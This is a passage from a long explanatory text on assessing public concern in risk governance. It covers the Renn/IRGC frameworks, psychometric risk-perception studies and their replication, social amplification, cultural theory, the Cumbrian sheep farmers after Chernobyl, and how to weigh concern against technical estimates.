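| Distrust of the company (trust, level 3 or 4) | People across the town | Survey, with the landfill as a likely cause | The survey did not ask about the regulator |
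| Unfair share of waste (equity, level 3) | People across the town | Survey | Compensation might change opinions |
| Protest (conflict potential) | About 2,000 people near the site and 3,600 elsewhere | Survey | People do not always do what they say |
| Lost milk sales (spill-over) | 12 farms | Hearing and economic estimate | The probability is unknown |

The researchers can't settle the level for trust because the Treasury's level 3 describes doubts about the company alone, while level 4 describes doubts about both the company and the body that manages the risk. They estimate protest by multiplying the survey percentages by the number of adults in each area. This estimate is probably too high, because people are more likely to say they will sign a petition than to sign one.

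The researchers pass on this table, the full survey results, a description of their methods and a short summary. The summary might state that lorry traffic is the most common worry near the site, that distrust extends well beyond the site, and that a scare could hurt farmers even if the plant never contaminated anything. It does not recommend building or rejecting the incinerator, or give a single score for public concern. The researchers should also use the summary to request an estimate of the accident risk on the school road, because most of the nearest residents worry about this risk and the appraisal would otherwise have no technical estimate of it.

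### Research about people and participation by them

The researchers in this example chose the sample, wrote the questions and interpreted the answers. The residents did not take part in the decision, which would have meant helping to make it or at least having a chance to argue with those who did. A woman who tells an interviewer that she is afraid of lorries has not agreed that a new access road would make the plant acceptable, and a council would be misusing her answer if it cited it as evidence of her consent.

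Participation is an equally poor substitute for concern assessment. If 200 people come to a public meeting about the incinerator, the council learns what those 200 people think, but parents who had to stay home with their children may think something else. A good survey needs a representative sample, whereas a public meeting should be open to anyone with a stake in the decision, even if most attendees hold a minority view.

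The Treasury lists assessing public concern and considering how far to involve the public in the decision as separate steps, in that order. One of its examples combines them. In 2002 the National Radiological Protection Board, which recommended limits on radiation exposure in Britain, held an open meeting in Birmingham about electromagnetic fields from sources such as power lines. The meeting was a form of participation because the discussion contributed to the board's proposals on exposure. The board also gave participants a questionnaire about what they had valued in the meeting and its outcomes. This research covered the participants' view of the meeting, so it could not show how concerned the wider public was about power lines.

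Renn wants scientific analysis to dominate the appraisal, and the white paper includes stakeholders mainly for what they know. They can give evidence at a structured hearing. When a risk is complex and experts disagree about the facts, people from industry or campaign groups can also join the experts' discussion if they have new or additional knowledge. For example, a dairy farmer who knows that smoke settles in the valley on winter mornings could join the discussion, whether or not other farmers share her view of the incinerator. She would have no veto, and the debate over whether the plant is tolerable comes later.

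IRGC blurred this division in 2017 by recommending that stakeholders be engaged in assessing perceptions and concerns as well as in making decisions. A reasonable argument for this change is that people who are only studied can't correct a researcher who has misunderstood them. The incinerator team could show its draft profile to the residents' association and the company and record any objections, without letting either of them rewrite the survey results.

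### The record of use

IRGC's main example of a concern assessment is the North Sea herring fishery, and some details in its account don't match the fishery's history. The stock did collapse in the mid-1970s, but the general ban on herring fishing began in 1977, two years after IRGC's date for the collapse, and fishing resumed in stages from 1981. Managers set catch limits after the reopening, so the emergency action of the 1990s was a cut in existing quotas. In mid-1996, the European Union and Norway halved that year's limit and restricted the catch of young herring by boats fishing for other species. The stock had recovered by 2003, as IRGC says.

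The causal claim is harder to accept. Lower catches explain much of the recovery, and unusually large numbers of young herring from 1998 and 2000 helped. Assessing fishermen's concerns might have contributed by making the cuts easier to accept, but IRGC mentions no survey or interviews and reports no findings about those concerns. It isn't clear that anyone carried out a concern assessment as the framework defines it.

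Nanotechnology is a better-documented case. IRGC's *Nanotechnology Risk Governance* (2018) reports that the council's project included two workshops and four stakeholder surveys, which it carried out in the second half of 2005 and published separately. The surveys covered the roles of governments, industry, research organisations and non-governmental organisations. They may have shown what these bodies thought about governing nanotechnology, which is not the same as what the public feared or expected from it.

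IRGC's work on unconventional gas, such as shale gas, is even weaker evidence. In 2017, IRGC presented it as an example of why stakeholder engagement matters, in the section on engagement rather than the one on concern assessment. It therefore supports a recommendation to involve people but does not show that anyone measured their concerns. In a 2014 paper, Renn and Klinke also recommend that planners interview key people and survey residents about their preferences and concerns before drawing up a plan. They remark that including people's concerns is "often forgotten" in practice.

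Public bodies have measured concerns more systematically, for their own purposes. The National Radiological Protection Board used enquiries from the public to identify common misperceptions and concerns, although people who contact a radiation agency are probably more worried than most. The European Food Safety Authority screened its requests for sensitive topics and ran quick opinion polls, mainly to plan its communication. The British government's risk perception survey has a far larger sample than most local studies could afford, but a council cannot use a national survey of this kind to find out whether the parents at one school are worried about lorries.

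## The perception research behind concern assessment

Much of the psychological research behind the Treasury's six factors uses the psychometric method. People rate many hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable each one is, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In the white paper, Renn drew on this work and on other research into how people classify risks, how alarm spreads and how cultural values affect fear.

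### Asking people about 30 hazards

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used existing statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts. He assumed that trial and error had led society to roughly the best balance of risk and benefit for each activity. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report his conclusion that the public will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, as from an involuntary hazard with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

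The three psychologists doubted Starr's assumptions and asked people directly. In 1978, with Fischhoff as lead author, they and two colleagues published a study in which 76 people judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in 2013. They kept the same 30 items and stayed close to the original instructions. One group of 33 people ranked the items by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a value of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so that 20 meant twice as risky. The other 42 did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if not, how many times safer the activity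 should be. Finally, they rated every item on nine seven-point scales.

The researchers averaged each rating across people, producing a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. They then calculated the correlations between scales across the hazards. For example, hazards that people saw as involuntary also tended to seem uncontrollable. When scales overlap like this, factor analysis can replace them with fewer combined scales, called factors. The first factor is the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the table, and the second captures the most of the remaining variation. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, from −1 to 1.

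| High end of the scale | Factor 1, 1978 | Factor 2, 1978 | Factor 1, 2013 | Factor 2, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed effects | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
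| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 2013 the first factor accounted for 47% of the total variation and the second for 37%, compared with 59% and 21% in 1978. The 47% is the sum of the first factor's nine squared loadings, 4.23, divided by nine, because each scale contributes one unit of variation.

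Psychologists usually call the first factor "unknown risk" and the second "dread risk". These names fit the 2013 results better than the original results, in which dread loaded about equally on both factors. Researchers chose the names by interpreting the factors, since factor analysis produces only numbers.

Slovic made the two factors widely known in a 1987 review in the journal *Science*, which included a map of 81 hazards based on 18 characteristics. The review also compared how 95 laypeople and 15 experts on risk assessment ranked the original 30 hazards. League members and students put nuclear power first, while the experts put it twentieth. Slovic and colleagues report that experts' judgements of risk closely follow annual deaths. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths are fairly similar to the technical estimates, but their judgements of risk also depend on things such as the potential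 for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

### What changed in the replication

The order of the hazards was similar after 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were rated among the riskiest in both studies. The two factors together predicted 60% of the variation in average perceived risk in 2013. They accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales, but factors that summarize the scales well need not predict perceived risk equally well.

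Surprisingly, hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor had lower perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered the nine scales separately, newer hazards seemed riskier, by about 14 points for each step on the scale. But hazards also seemed riskier, by about 17 points a step, when the people exposed knew the risks more precisely. Newness and lack of knowledge therefore had opposite effects, even though they belong to the same factor. More control was also linked to more perceived risk, the reverse of what the theory would suggest. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, none of these separate estimates is very reliable. Still, an assessor shouldn't assume that a technology will seem risky just because it is unfamiliar.

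Another result did not replicate. In 1978 people wanted the largest reductions in the hazards that seemed riskiest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically reliable. The 2013 averages look odd. The risk group wanted skiing and police work to be about 12 times safer but considered the current risks of smoking and handguns about right. The benefit group's answers were similar, so a few careless participants probably don't explain the pattern. It could come from a mistake in matching figures to activities, though Fox-Glassman and Weber report no such mistake. This part of the replication is weak evidence that people have stopped wanting action on the risks they consider largest.

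Shifts in individual hazards also need caution because both samples were small and the populations differed. Nuclear power fell from an outlier on the unknown factor to tenth of the 30 hazards, while vaccinations rose on both factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber connect the rise to public arguments over vaccines. They also say that vaccinations had the largest gap between what scientists know and what exposed people know, but their table shows larger gaps for antibiotics (1.79 points) and food colouring (1.81) than for vaccinations (1.59).

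### The effect of averaging

The most serious criticism of the method is that it mostly analyses averages, which hide disagreement between participants. Participants in the replication agreed only moderately about which hazards were riskier. They scored 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), compared with 0.50 in 1978.

For example, suppose ratings of risk vary for two reasons. Some hazards seem riskier than others to everybody, which contributes a variance of 1, and people also disagree about each hazard for reasons of their own, which adds a variance of 4. Suppose dread predicts the shared part perfectly and the rest not at all. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual ratings. If researchers average the same ratings across 100 people, the disagreements mostly cancel out and their variance falls to 4/100, or 0.04. Dread then explains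 1/1.04, or about 96%, of the variation in the averages.

The 20% in this example is close to the figure critics report from real data. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* says the model explains about 20% of the variance in perceived risk, and calls its claim to explain more a "statistical illusion" caused by using averages. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* gives the same figure for individuals, and perhaps 15% for how far they tolerate a risk or want it reduced.

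The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has pressed this criticism for many years. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he also argues that the model leaves out an important factor in whether people accept a technology, which is the sense that it tampers with nature. According to Times Higher Education, opposition to nuclear waste sites depends mostly on whether people see the hazard as unnatural, and much less on newness or dread. This is useful to an assessor, and the nine original scales would not reveal it. But seeing the hazard as unnatural might partly result from opposition, since people who already dislike a waste site may be readier to call it unnatural.

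The psychometric researchers had noticed the averaging problem themselves. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed their 95 laypeople's answers one hazard at a time, to see whether the people who dreaded a hazard more also considered it riskier. The correlations were much lower than those across hazards. Dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or more for only 13 of the 30 hazards, and likelihood of death did so for 22. Voluntariness had a correlation stronger than 0.30 in either direction only for pesticides. Perceived risk and the wish to reduce it correlated at 0.81 across hazards, but at an average of 0.43 across people. Squared, these correlations correspond to 66% and 18% shared variation.

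Slovic and colleagues describe this as modest support for applying the theory to individuals, and suggest why the figures might be too low. Careless answers and different ways of using a scale affect individual ratings more than averages. A correlation also needs variation, so if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people consider it riskier than others do. Gardner and colleagues deliberately recruited people with very different opinions of nuclear power, from environmental campaigners to nuclear engineers. Among 367 respondents, they found many of the relationships that earlier studies had found across hazards.

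*Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concludes that the usual factors explain more about individual participants than researchers had thought. Its two factors are catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?*, Sjöberg (2002) criticises two earlier defences, one for a very small convenience sample and the other for a very low response rate, and says that both found the same low explained variance as before. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Sjöberg (2006) argues that research using the same misleading method has sustained the accepted view.

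He is right that repeating an average doesn't show that it describes individuals. But the averages are legitimate evidence about differences between hazards, which is what the original researchers set out to study. An assessor can use them to ask why a town worries more about a chemical plant than about its roads, though they are a poor guide to why one resident fears the plant and her neighbour doesn't.

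### Renn's five patterns

The psychometric method treats a hazard as a set of separate qualities. In the white paper, Renn also describes five broader images of risk, called semantic patterns, each of which combines several qualities. When people associate a new risk with one of these patterns, they base their expectations on that pattern before they know much about the risk.

| Pattern | What people have in mind | Typical example | Likely effect |
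|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate threat | A man-made source that could cause a disaster at any moment | Nuclear plant | A low probability gives little reassurance |
| Blow of fate | A rare natural event | Flood | People may feel safe for years after it happens |
| Personal challenge | A danger they choose and overcome by skill | Mountain climbing | People resist attempts to remove it |
| Gamble | A chance to win or lose money | Lottery | People think about stakes and odds |
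| Insidious danger | Delayed harm from something they cannot detect | Pesticide residues | People depend on what others tell them |

The first two patterns can lead to different mistakes about probability. People who see a reactor as an immediate threat may take randomness to mean that an accident could happen tomorrow, and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. People who see floods as a blow of fate may think they come in cycles. But if years are independent, a flood with a 1% chance each year is just as likely the year after one occurs. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

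Trust matters most in the insidious danger pattern, because people cannot see or taste a hazard such as a pesticide residue and have to rely on laboratories, companies or campaigners. People who trust the regulator may accept a small dose, while those who don't are likely to demand zero exposure and to look for somebody to blame when illness appears.

Suppose a company plans to add an engineered bacterium to soil. Residents who liken it to pesticide residues will probably ask about long-term effects and who did the tests, while those who imagine it escaping and multiplying will ask about the worst case. A leaflet giving the yearly probability of an escape would not address either group's questions very well. An assessor can find out which image people have by asking what the product reminds them of.

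Some evidence suggests that such comparisons matter. Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar 18 hazards were, without giving them any qualities to rate. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suspected that similarity might affect how people respond to new risks. They cited the poisoning of Tylenol, an American painkiller, which seemed to make people afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of foods, which are just as easy to tamper with.

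This supports the general idea of grouping risks by resemblance, but not Renn's five categories specifically. One hazard can also fit several of them. A river flood may seem like a blow of fate until people learn that a badly maintained dam caused it.

### Social amplification

Some accidents cause far more disruption than their casualties would suggest. Analysts once tried to allow for this by giving an accident that kills *N* people a social cost of *N*ᵅ, with α greater than 1. If α is 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 1,000 accidents that kill one each. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, so the formula gives it a social cost of zero for any value of α. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors and higher construction costs.

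Slovic and colleagues think the missing element is what people learn from an accident about the future. When a bus skids on ice, people have no reason to think buses have become more dangerous, but if a new model crashes because its steering is badly designed, every bus of that model is suspect. They asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents and found that expected grief depended on the number of deaths, while worry and the effort the women wanted to put into prevention depended more on how much could be learned from the accident about future danger.

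They then asked 78 students to rate, for each of 30 hazards, how strong a warning a small accident that killed one or two people would be. The ratings correlated 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with a combination of the two. These are averages again, and the accidents were hypothetical, but an assessor can use the result to predict that a small accident with a dreaded and poorly understood technology is likely to attract much more attention than an equally deadly bicycle accident.

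Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) built a wider framework around this idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. In their framework, an event produces signals, such as a press report, a warning from a scientist or a neighbour's story. People and organisations that pass on a signal can strengthen or weaken it by choosing what to include, repeating it or adding their own interpretation. People who hear it may then stop buying a product, move away, sue or demand new rules. The resulting losses can spread from one company to its competitors and the whole industry, and confidence in the regulator can fall.

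Signals can also weaken. Households may ignore radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, because it has no smell, no culprit and little news value. An agency that looks only for exaggerated fears would miss such cases.

In 1993 William Burns and colleagues, several of whom had helped to devise the framework, fitted statistical models to 108 hazard events in the United States. They concluded that social processes mattered about as much as direct damage in determining an event's full consequences. This supports the claim that an estimate limited to deaths and damage can leave out a large part of the consequences. However, the researchers were explaining past events, and they relied on expert estimates of the social and economic effects. A model that fits past events may do much worse at predicting the next one, especially if it requires a forecast of news coverage.

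The framework is hard to refute because it can explain an uproar over a small accident by saying the signals grew, and the lack of one by saying they faded. To test it, researchers would have to predict which will happen. The word "amplification" can also mislead, because it implies that the expert estimate is the true signal and everything above it is noise. Residents who oppose a factory because its owner concealed an earlier leak may be reacting to a fact that the emissions estimate did not include.

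### Cultural theory

Psychometric studies mostly explain fear by the characteristics of the hazard. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that this ignores the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. According to cultural theory, people select which risks to fear based on how they prefer society to be organised. Egalitarians tend to fear technologies that enrich large companies at others' expense, while individualists see opportunities and fear restrictions on markets. Those who favour hierarchy worry about disorder and are more willing to trust official experts. Fatalists see little point in trying to control events.

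IRGC used cultural theory as one of the foundations of its 2015 guidelines on emerging risks, but the theory has predicted individuals' fears poorly. It has explained no more than 5–10% of the variance in perceived risk, a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3. An assessor who knows only that a resident is an egalitarian can't reliably predict the resident's opinion of a particular factory.

Supporters can reply that the theory was about groups and institutions, which a short questionnaire about values measures poorly. The theory might still explain why two organisations keep disagreeing about the same evidence. Values may also become more important as people learn about a subject. In a 2009 experiment with more than 1,800 Americans, Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found little cultural division over nanotechnology among people given no information about it, while those who read balanced information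 divided along cultural lines. A survey taken before a controversy could therefore underestimate the effect of values, though the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that culture determines most of what people fear.

### Biases and reasons

Some judgements about risk are factual errors, which officials can correct without dismissing anyone's values. Tversky and Kahneman used "availability" for the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people about 41 causes of death, the participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many. Accidents are easier to recall, partly because newspapers report them more often.

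IRGC gave biases more prominence in its 2017 text than Renn had in the white paper, and looked to nudging as a response. Nudging means changing how a choice is presented, for instance by making one option the default, without removing the others.

This approach works best when people want the result but fail to act on it. For example, a household may want a smoke alarm but never order one, so a landlord could install it unless the tenant objects. The approach works much less well for disputes about fairness. If residents think a company profits from a waste plant while they breathe its fumes, making compensation easier to accept than to refuse may reduce the number of refusals without making the arrangement any fairer.

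Control can be a good reason to accept a risk. A climber chooses to face the danger and can turn back when the weather changes. A person who lives below a dam has neither choice. The same person can consistently accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death on a mountain and object to the same chance at home. She would be mistaken only if she misjudged how much control she has, like a driver who thinks his skill will protect him from other people's errors.

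Concerns about fairness are similar. Residents who are wrong about who profits from the waste plant could learn the truth from its accounts, but the accounts couldn't refute their view that the people who profit should also bear the risk. IRGC's separate question about conflicts over values allows for such a view.

The evidence also suggests that ignorance accounts for only a small part of public concern. Sjöberg found that people who know more about a risk tend to judge it smaller, but the correlation is only about 0.2, so knowledge accounts for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk. Even this correlation may not be an effect of knowledge, since people who like a technology may read more about it. If most of a company's opponents remain opposed after it explains the facts perfectly, this doesn't show that they failed to understand. Whether their reasons should change the decision is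 a separate question.

### From perception to protest

The participants in these studies rated hazards, judged imaginary accidents or said how much they wanted a risk reduced, so none of the studies measured whether people protested. Sjöberg came closer to a real conflict by surveying 2,523 people in municipalities that were debating whether to accept nuclear waste, but their answers still described perceptions and attitudes.

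Perceived risk is an uncertain guide to whether an individual wants action. Slovic and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between perceived risk and the wish for risk reduction. If both are normally distributed, a person with above-average perceived risk has about a 64% chance of also having an above-average wish for risk reduction, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. If that wish had, for example, a correlation of 0.3 with attending a protest, and perceived risk affected attendance in no other way, the correlation between perceived risk and attendance would be only 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.13.

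An assessor can compare hazards with more confidence. If a proposed plant scores high on dread and uses a poorly understood process, the assessor can reasonably expect more demands for regulation than over a familiar warehouse, and a stronger reaction to a minor accident. Those scores cannot predict the size or date of a demonstration. Better evidence would be whether residents have organised before, whether a group already has money and a lawyer, and what people say they would do if the council approved the plant.

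## How concern findings are weighed against technical estimates

Officials who receive a concern assessment must decide how much it should count against the technical estimate. In the incinerator example, the expected number of extra cancer cases near the site was 0.004, while 80% of the people living there thought the plan was unfair to the town. To combine these findings, officials have to judge which matters more. In the white paper, Renn sets out the steps of that judgement and who has authority over which question, but he doesn't say how much weight concern should have.

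### Where the findings enter

Renn brings in concern findings at three points after the appraisal:

| Judgement | Concern findings | Other considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | Perceptions, social and economic effects | Risk estimates, confidence intervals, properties of the hazard |
| Seriousness of the risk | Effects on equity, public acceptance | Legal requirements, comparisons with other risks |
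| Acceptable, tolerable or intolerable | Social mobilisation potential, scope for compensation | Benefits, possible substitutes, political priorities |

The risk profile and the judgement of seriousness belong to characterisation, in which assessors draw the evidence together. The final judgement belongs to evaluation, which depends on values. Oddly, equity and public acceptance are treated as part of characterisation. A survey can establish that 53% of a town calls a plan unfair, but whether the plan is unfair is a question about values. Assessors who call a risk serious because people call the plan unfair have already begun to answer that question.

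A geothermal project in Basel provides an example of an equity finding. Drilling set off several earthquakes above magnitude 3, and the authorities stopped the work and ordered a risk study. iNTeg-Risk, a European research project on emerging risks, noted in its appraisal that 5,000 households would benefit directly, while 542,000 residents would feel the tremors. Even with two people in each household, that is about 54 exposed residents for every person who would benefit. The area at risk of damage also didn't match the area that would get the heat. It isn't clear how much the equity problem contributed to the project's end, because the project had also cost a lot in compensation and destroyed much of the public's trust.

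Using mobilisation potential is harder to defend. Suppose two towns face identical landfill sites and dislike them equally, but only one has a residents' association with a lawyer. If officials treat likely protest as a reason to call a risk intolerable, the waste will go to the town that is less able to protest. The prospect of a lawsuit is a good reason to allow more time or to negotiate, but it doesn't show that people who can afford to sue deserve more protection.

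### Who has authority over which question

Renn rejects two positions on how much authority public views should have. The first is that only the scientific concept of risk is valid, so officials should treat differing public perceptions as errors and correct them through education. Education can correct a factual mistake, but it doesn't answer an objection to unfairness.

According to the other position, no general standard can show that one concept of risk is better than another. Scientific and lay concepts therefore compete as equals, and the groups that hold them must negotiate. But some disagreements have a right answer. If villagers think their well is clean and a chemist finds arsenic in it, a compromise won't make the water safer. A negotiation over facts would also favour whoever negotiates best, which is often the company that creates the risk.

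Renn holds that every group may say what matters, while experts judge how much an activity affects it. In the incinerator example, parents could insist that officials consider the road past the school, but they could not decide by vote how many accidents the lorries would cause. Traffic engineers would estimate that number, and they would have to do so even if the road was missing from their original assignment.

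This division makes sense for most physical harms, but it doesn't fully cover concerns such as fairness. An economist can calculate who pays and who benefits, but has no special authority on how unfair the result is. For a criterion like fairness, the public or its representatives have to judge both whether it matters and how badly a plan violates it.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Renn's division is also difficult to apply when the disputed facts are local or practical. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied such a case among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, describes what followed. The agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit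 of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). On 20 June, it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks.

The three-week period had a scientific basis. Lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels that took in no more caesium would fall to about 450 in 21 days. The ministry's scientists believed that the soil would trap the caesium and keep it out of new grass, as research on lowland clay soils suggested. But the upland soils were mainly acidic and rich in organic matter, and caesium can remain available to plants in such soils for decades. The Macaulay Institute's *Radiocaesium* likewise attributes the long contamination to soils that did not hold caesium as predicted.

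Measurements in 1987 confirmed that lambs lose caesium quickly on cleaner pasture, as the scientists had expected, but showed that the scientists had underestimated how long contamination would persist on the hills. Lambs that researchers moved to lowland pasture lost half their caesium in about 10 days, while those left on the hills lost very little between late July and mid-September. By then the government had made the ban indefinite. The restrictions initially covered more than 4 million sheep on nearly 10,000 farms, and the last ended in 2012.

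Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers at length in the late 1980s. The farmers normally moved lambs from the hills to better pasture, fattened them for about three weeks and then sold them for slaughter. When officials told them to wait, they didn't have enough good grass. Lambs that stayed too long lost condition and value, and their sale was the farmers' only large income of the year. The best time to sell also depended on prices, disease and the health of the breeding ewes. Farmers learned how to judge this from older farmers and did not write it down, and officials largely ignored their knowledge.

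Wynne also describes a trial in which scientists fenced sheep into plots to test bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep were used to open ground and would do badly in pens, spoiling the results. The scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason.

These questions were about how far the ban and the trial affected things that everyone valued, so Renn would assign them to experts, who in this case were the farmers. The farmers probably couldn't have corrected the prediction about caesium, because farming gave them no way to know how it behaves in peat. That required scientists who knew upland soils. Even if the ministry had asked those scientists, it would still have needed the farmers to explain what a longer ban would do to a hill farm.

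Some farmers suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, formerly Windscale, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. They could not check, because nobody had measured radioactivity in the nearby uplands before 1986. Physicists could investigate the source because fresh Chernobyl fallout contained far more of the short-lived isotope caesium-134 than fallout from the 1950s did. But their findings would persuade the farmers only if the farmers trusted them. Wynne found that the farmers judged the experts' institutions partly by their past behaviour, and were themselves ambivalent about where the caesium came from. The farmers' doubts were a good reason for an independent check, but not evidence that Sellafield was the source.

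*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992), a paper on the case, takes it as established that people's acceptance of science depends mainly on whether they trust the institutions behind it. Wynne then argues that this trust depends on the social relationships and identities that people feel the science affects. In Cumbria, official statements sounded far too certain to people who dealt with unpredictable conditions every day. Scientists from a local research institute gained more trust because they admitted what they didn't know.

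### Expertise without credentials

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans use the sheep-farmer case to argue for separating expertise from political rights. They call expertise contributory if it is enough to take part in the work of a field. On this view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts on sheep and hill pasture, and it was a mistake to treat them as laypeople. A shopper in London had the same political rights but no such expertise. Collins and Evans therefore recommend more public involvement in some technical decisions and less in others.

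Renn's division still works if "expert" means anyone with relevant knowledge that others can test. He and Klinke moved towards this view in their paper on urban planning. They saw little point in using public concerns to resolve complexity, but made an exception for local or indigenous knowledge that helps to explain causes and effects. IRGC went further in an online summary of the framework, recommending that stakeholders be engaged "to participate in a risk assessment". This approach still depends on someone recognising whose knowledge is relevant, which the ministry did not do in 1986.

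According to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge*, researchers have suggested in many case studies that local knowledge was more sensitive to local conditions than expert accounts were. But researchers often choose to study disputes in which the experts made a mistake, so these cases don't show that local people usually know better. A village that wrongly blamed a factory for a few chance illnesses would be less likely to become a famous case study.

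### An example without fixed weights

The framework has no fixed weights for combining harm and concern, so people who agree on both can still disagree about which risk to address first. Suppose an agency can deal with only one of two risks this year. On scales from 0 to 10, risk A scores 2 for harm and 8 for concern, and risk B scores 5 for harm and 3 for concern. Risk A ranks higher if the two scores count equally, but risk B ranks higher if harm counts twice as much as concern.

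If harm has weight *w* and concern has weight 1 − *w*, A's combined score is 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 6*w*, and B's is 5*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 2*w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.625.

| Weight on harm | Score of A | Score of B | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 0.625 | 4.25 | 4.25 | Equal |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4.5 | B |

Two officials could therefore accept the same findings and still choose different risks. The choice also depends on the scales used. If a differently worded survey had put concern about A at 6 instead of 8, the scores would be equal at a weight of 0.5.

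An agency can also set the weights unintentionally. Suppose it scores harm, perceptions, public acceptance and mobilisation potential separately and takes the average. Harm then has a weight of only 0.25. If all three measures of concern give the same scores as before, A wins by 6.5 to 3.5, but the agency may have counted the same residents' fear three times.

Renn does not ask for a combined score, so officials could use a different kind of rule. They might, for example, deal with any risk that scores at least 5 for harm before they consider concern, which would put B first. Leaving the choice open is reasonable in a framework for risks as different as food additives and dams, but it lets officials choose the risk they prefer and find weights that justify it afterwards. Publishing the weight at which the ranking changes would make this harder. Critics could then ask an agency that used weighted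 scores and put A first why it gave concern more than 37.5% of the weight.

### Renn and Klinke's revisions

Renn and Klinke later refined the judgement of tolerability but did not add weights. They use a traffic-light diagram that plots the probability of a risk against its consequences. Acceptable risks are green, tolerable ones yellow and intolerable ones red. Because some critics found this too simple, Renn and Klinke added a light green zone and an orange zone for risks near the boundaries. Managers concentrate on yellow risks and on those in the two new zones, where people disagree about the classification.

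This diagram has no axis for concern, so concern can affect the classification mainly by changing where people draw the boundaries. Some Swiss cantons have tried to set these boundaries by consensus at round tables of industry representatives, officials, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups.

Renn and Klinke also distinguish between two kinds of ambiguity. Interpretative ambiguity arises when people share values but disagree about what the evidence means, and they would leave this judgement to experts in risk and concern assessment. Normative ambiguity arises when people accept the evidence but disagree about values, and here they want the legitimate decision-makers to hold a discussion about those values. Climate change involves both kinds, so it needs both expert judgement and a discussion about values.

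Flood protection is an example of normative ambiguity. Suppose a city must choose between defences against a flood with a 1% chance each year and defences against one with a 0.5% chance. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood reaching the design level is about 26% in the first case and 14% in the second. Engineers can calculate these probabilities, but they have no special authority to say whether the extra protection is worth its cost.

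For highly ambiguous risks, Renn and Klinke also want the affected public to take part, starting with the question of whether the dispute is about risk at all. For example, people who oppose a large apartment block may accept that it is safe but dislike the way of life it would bring.

### Fear and life-saving budgets

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and elsewhere, that governments waste life-saving resources when they respond to public fear. He thinks people who vividly imagine a terrible outcome often ignore how unlikely it is. Suppose a government has £10 million and can prevent either 2 deaths from a feared chemical or 20 deaths on the roads. If it spends the money on the chemical because people are more afraid of it, 18 more people die.

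The weight given to public concern could affect how many deaths are prevented. In the 1990s, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year, at no extra cost, by moving money between life-saving programmes. Their estimate does not show how much of the misallocation came from public fear, since lobbying and separate agency budgets could also have caused it.

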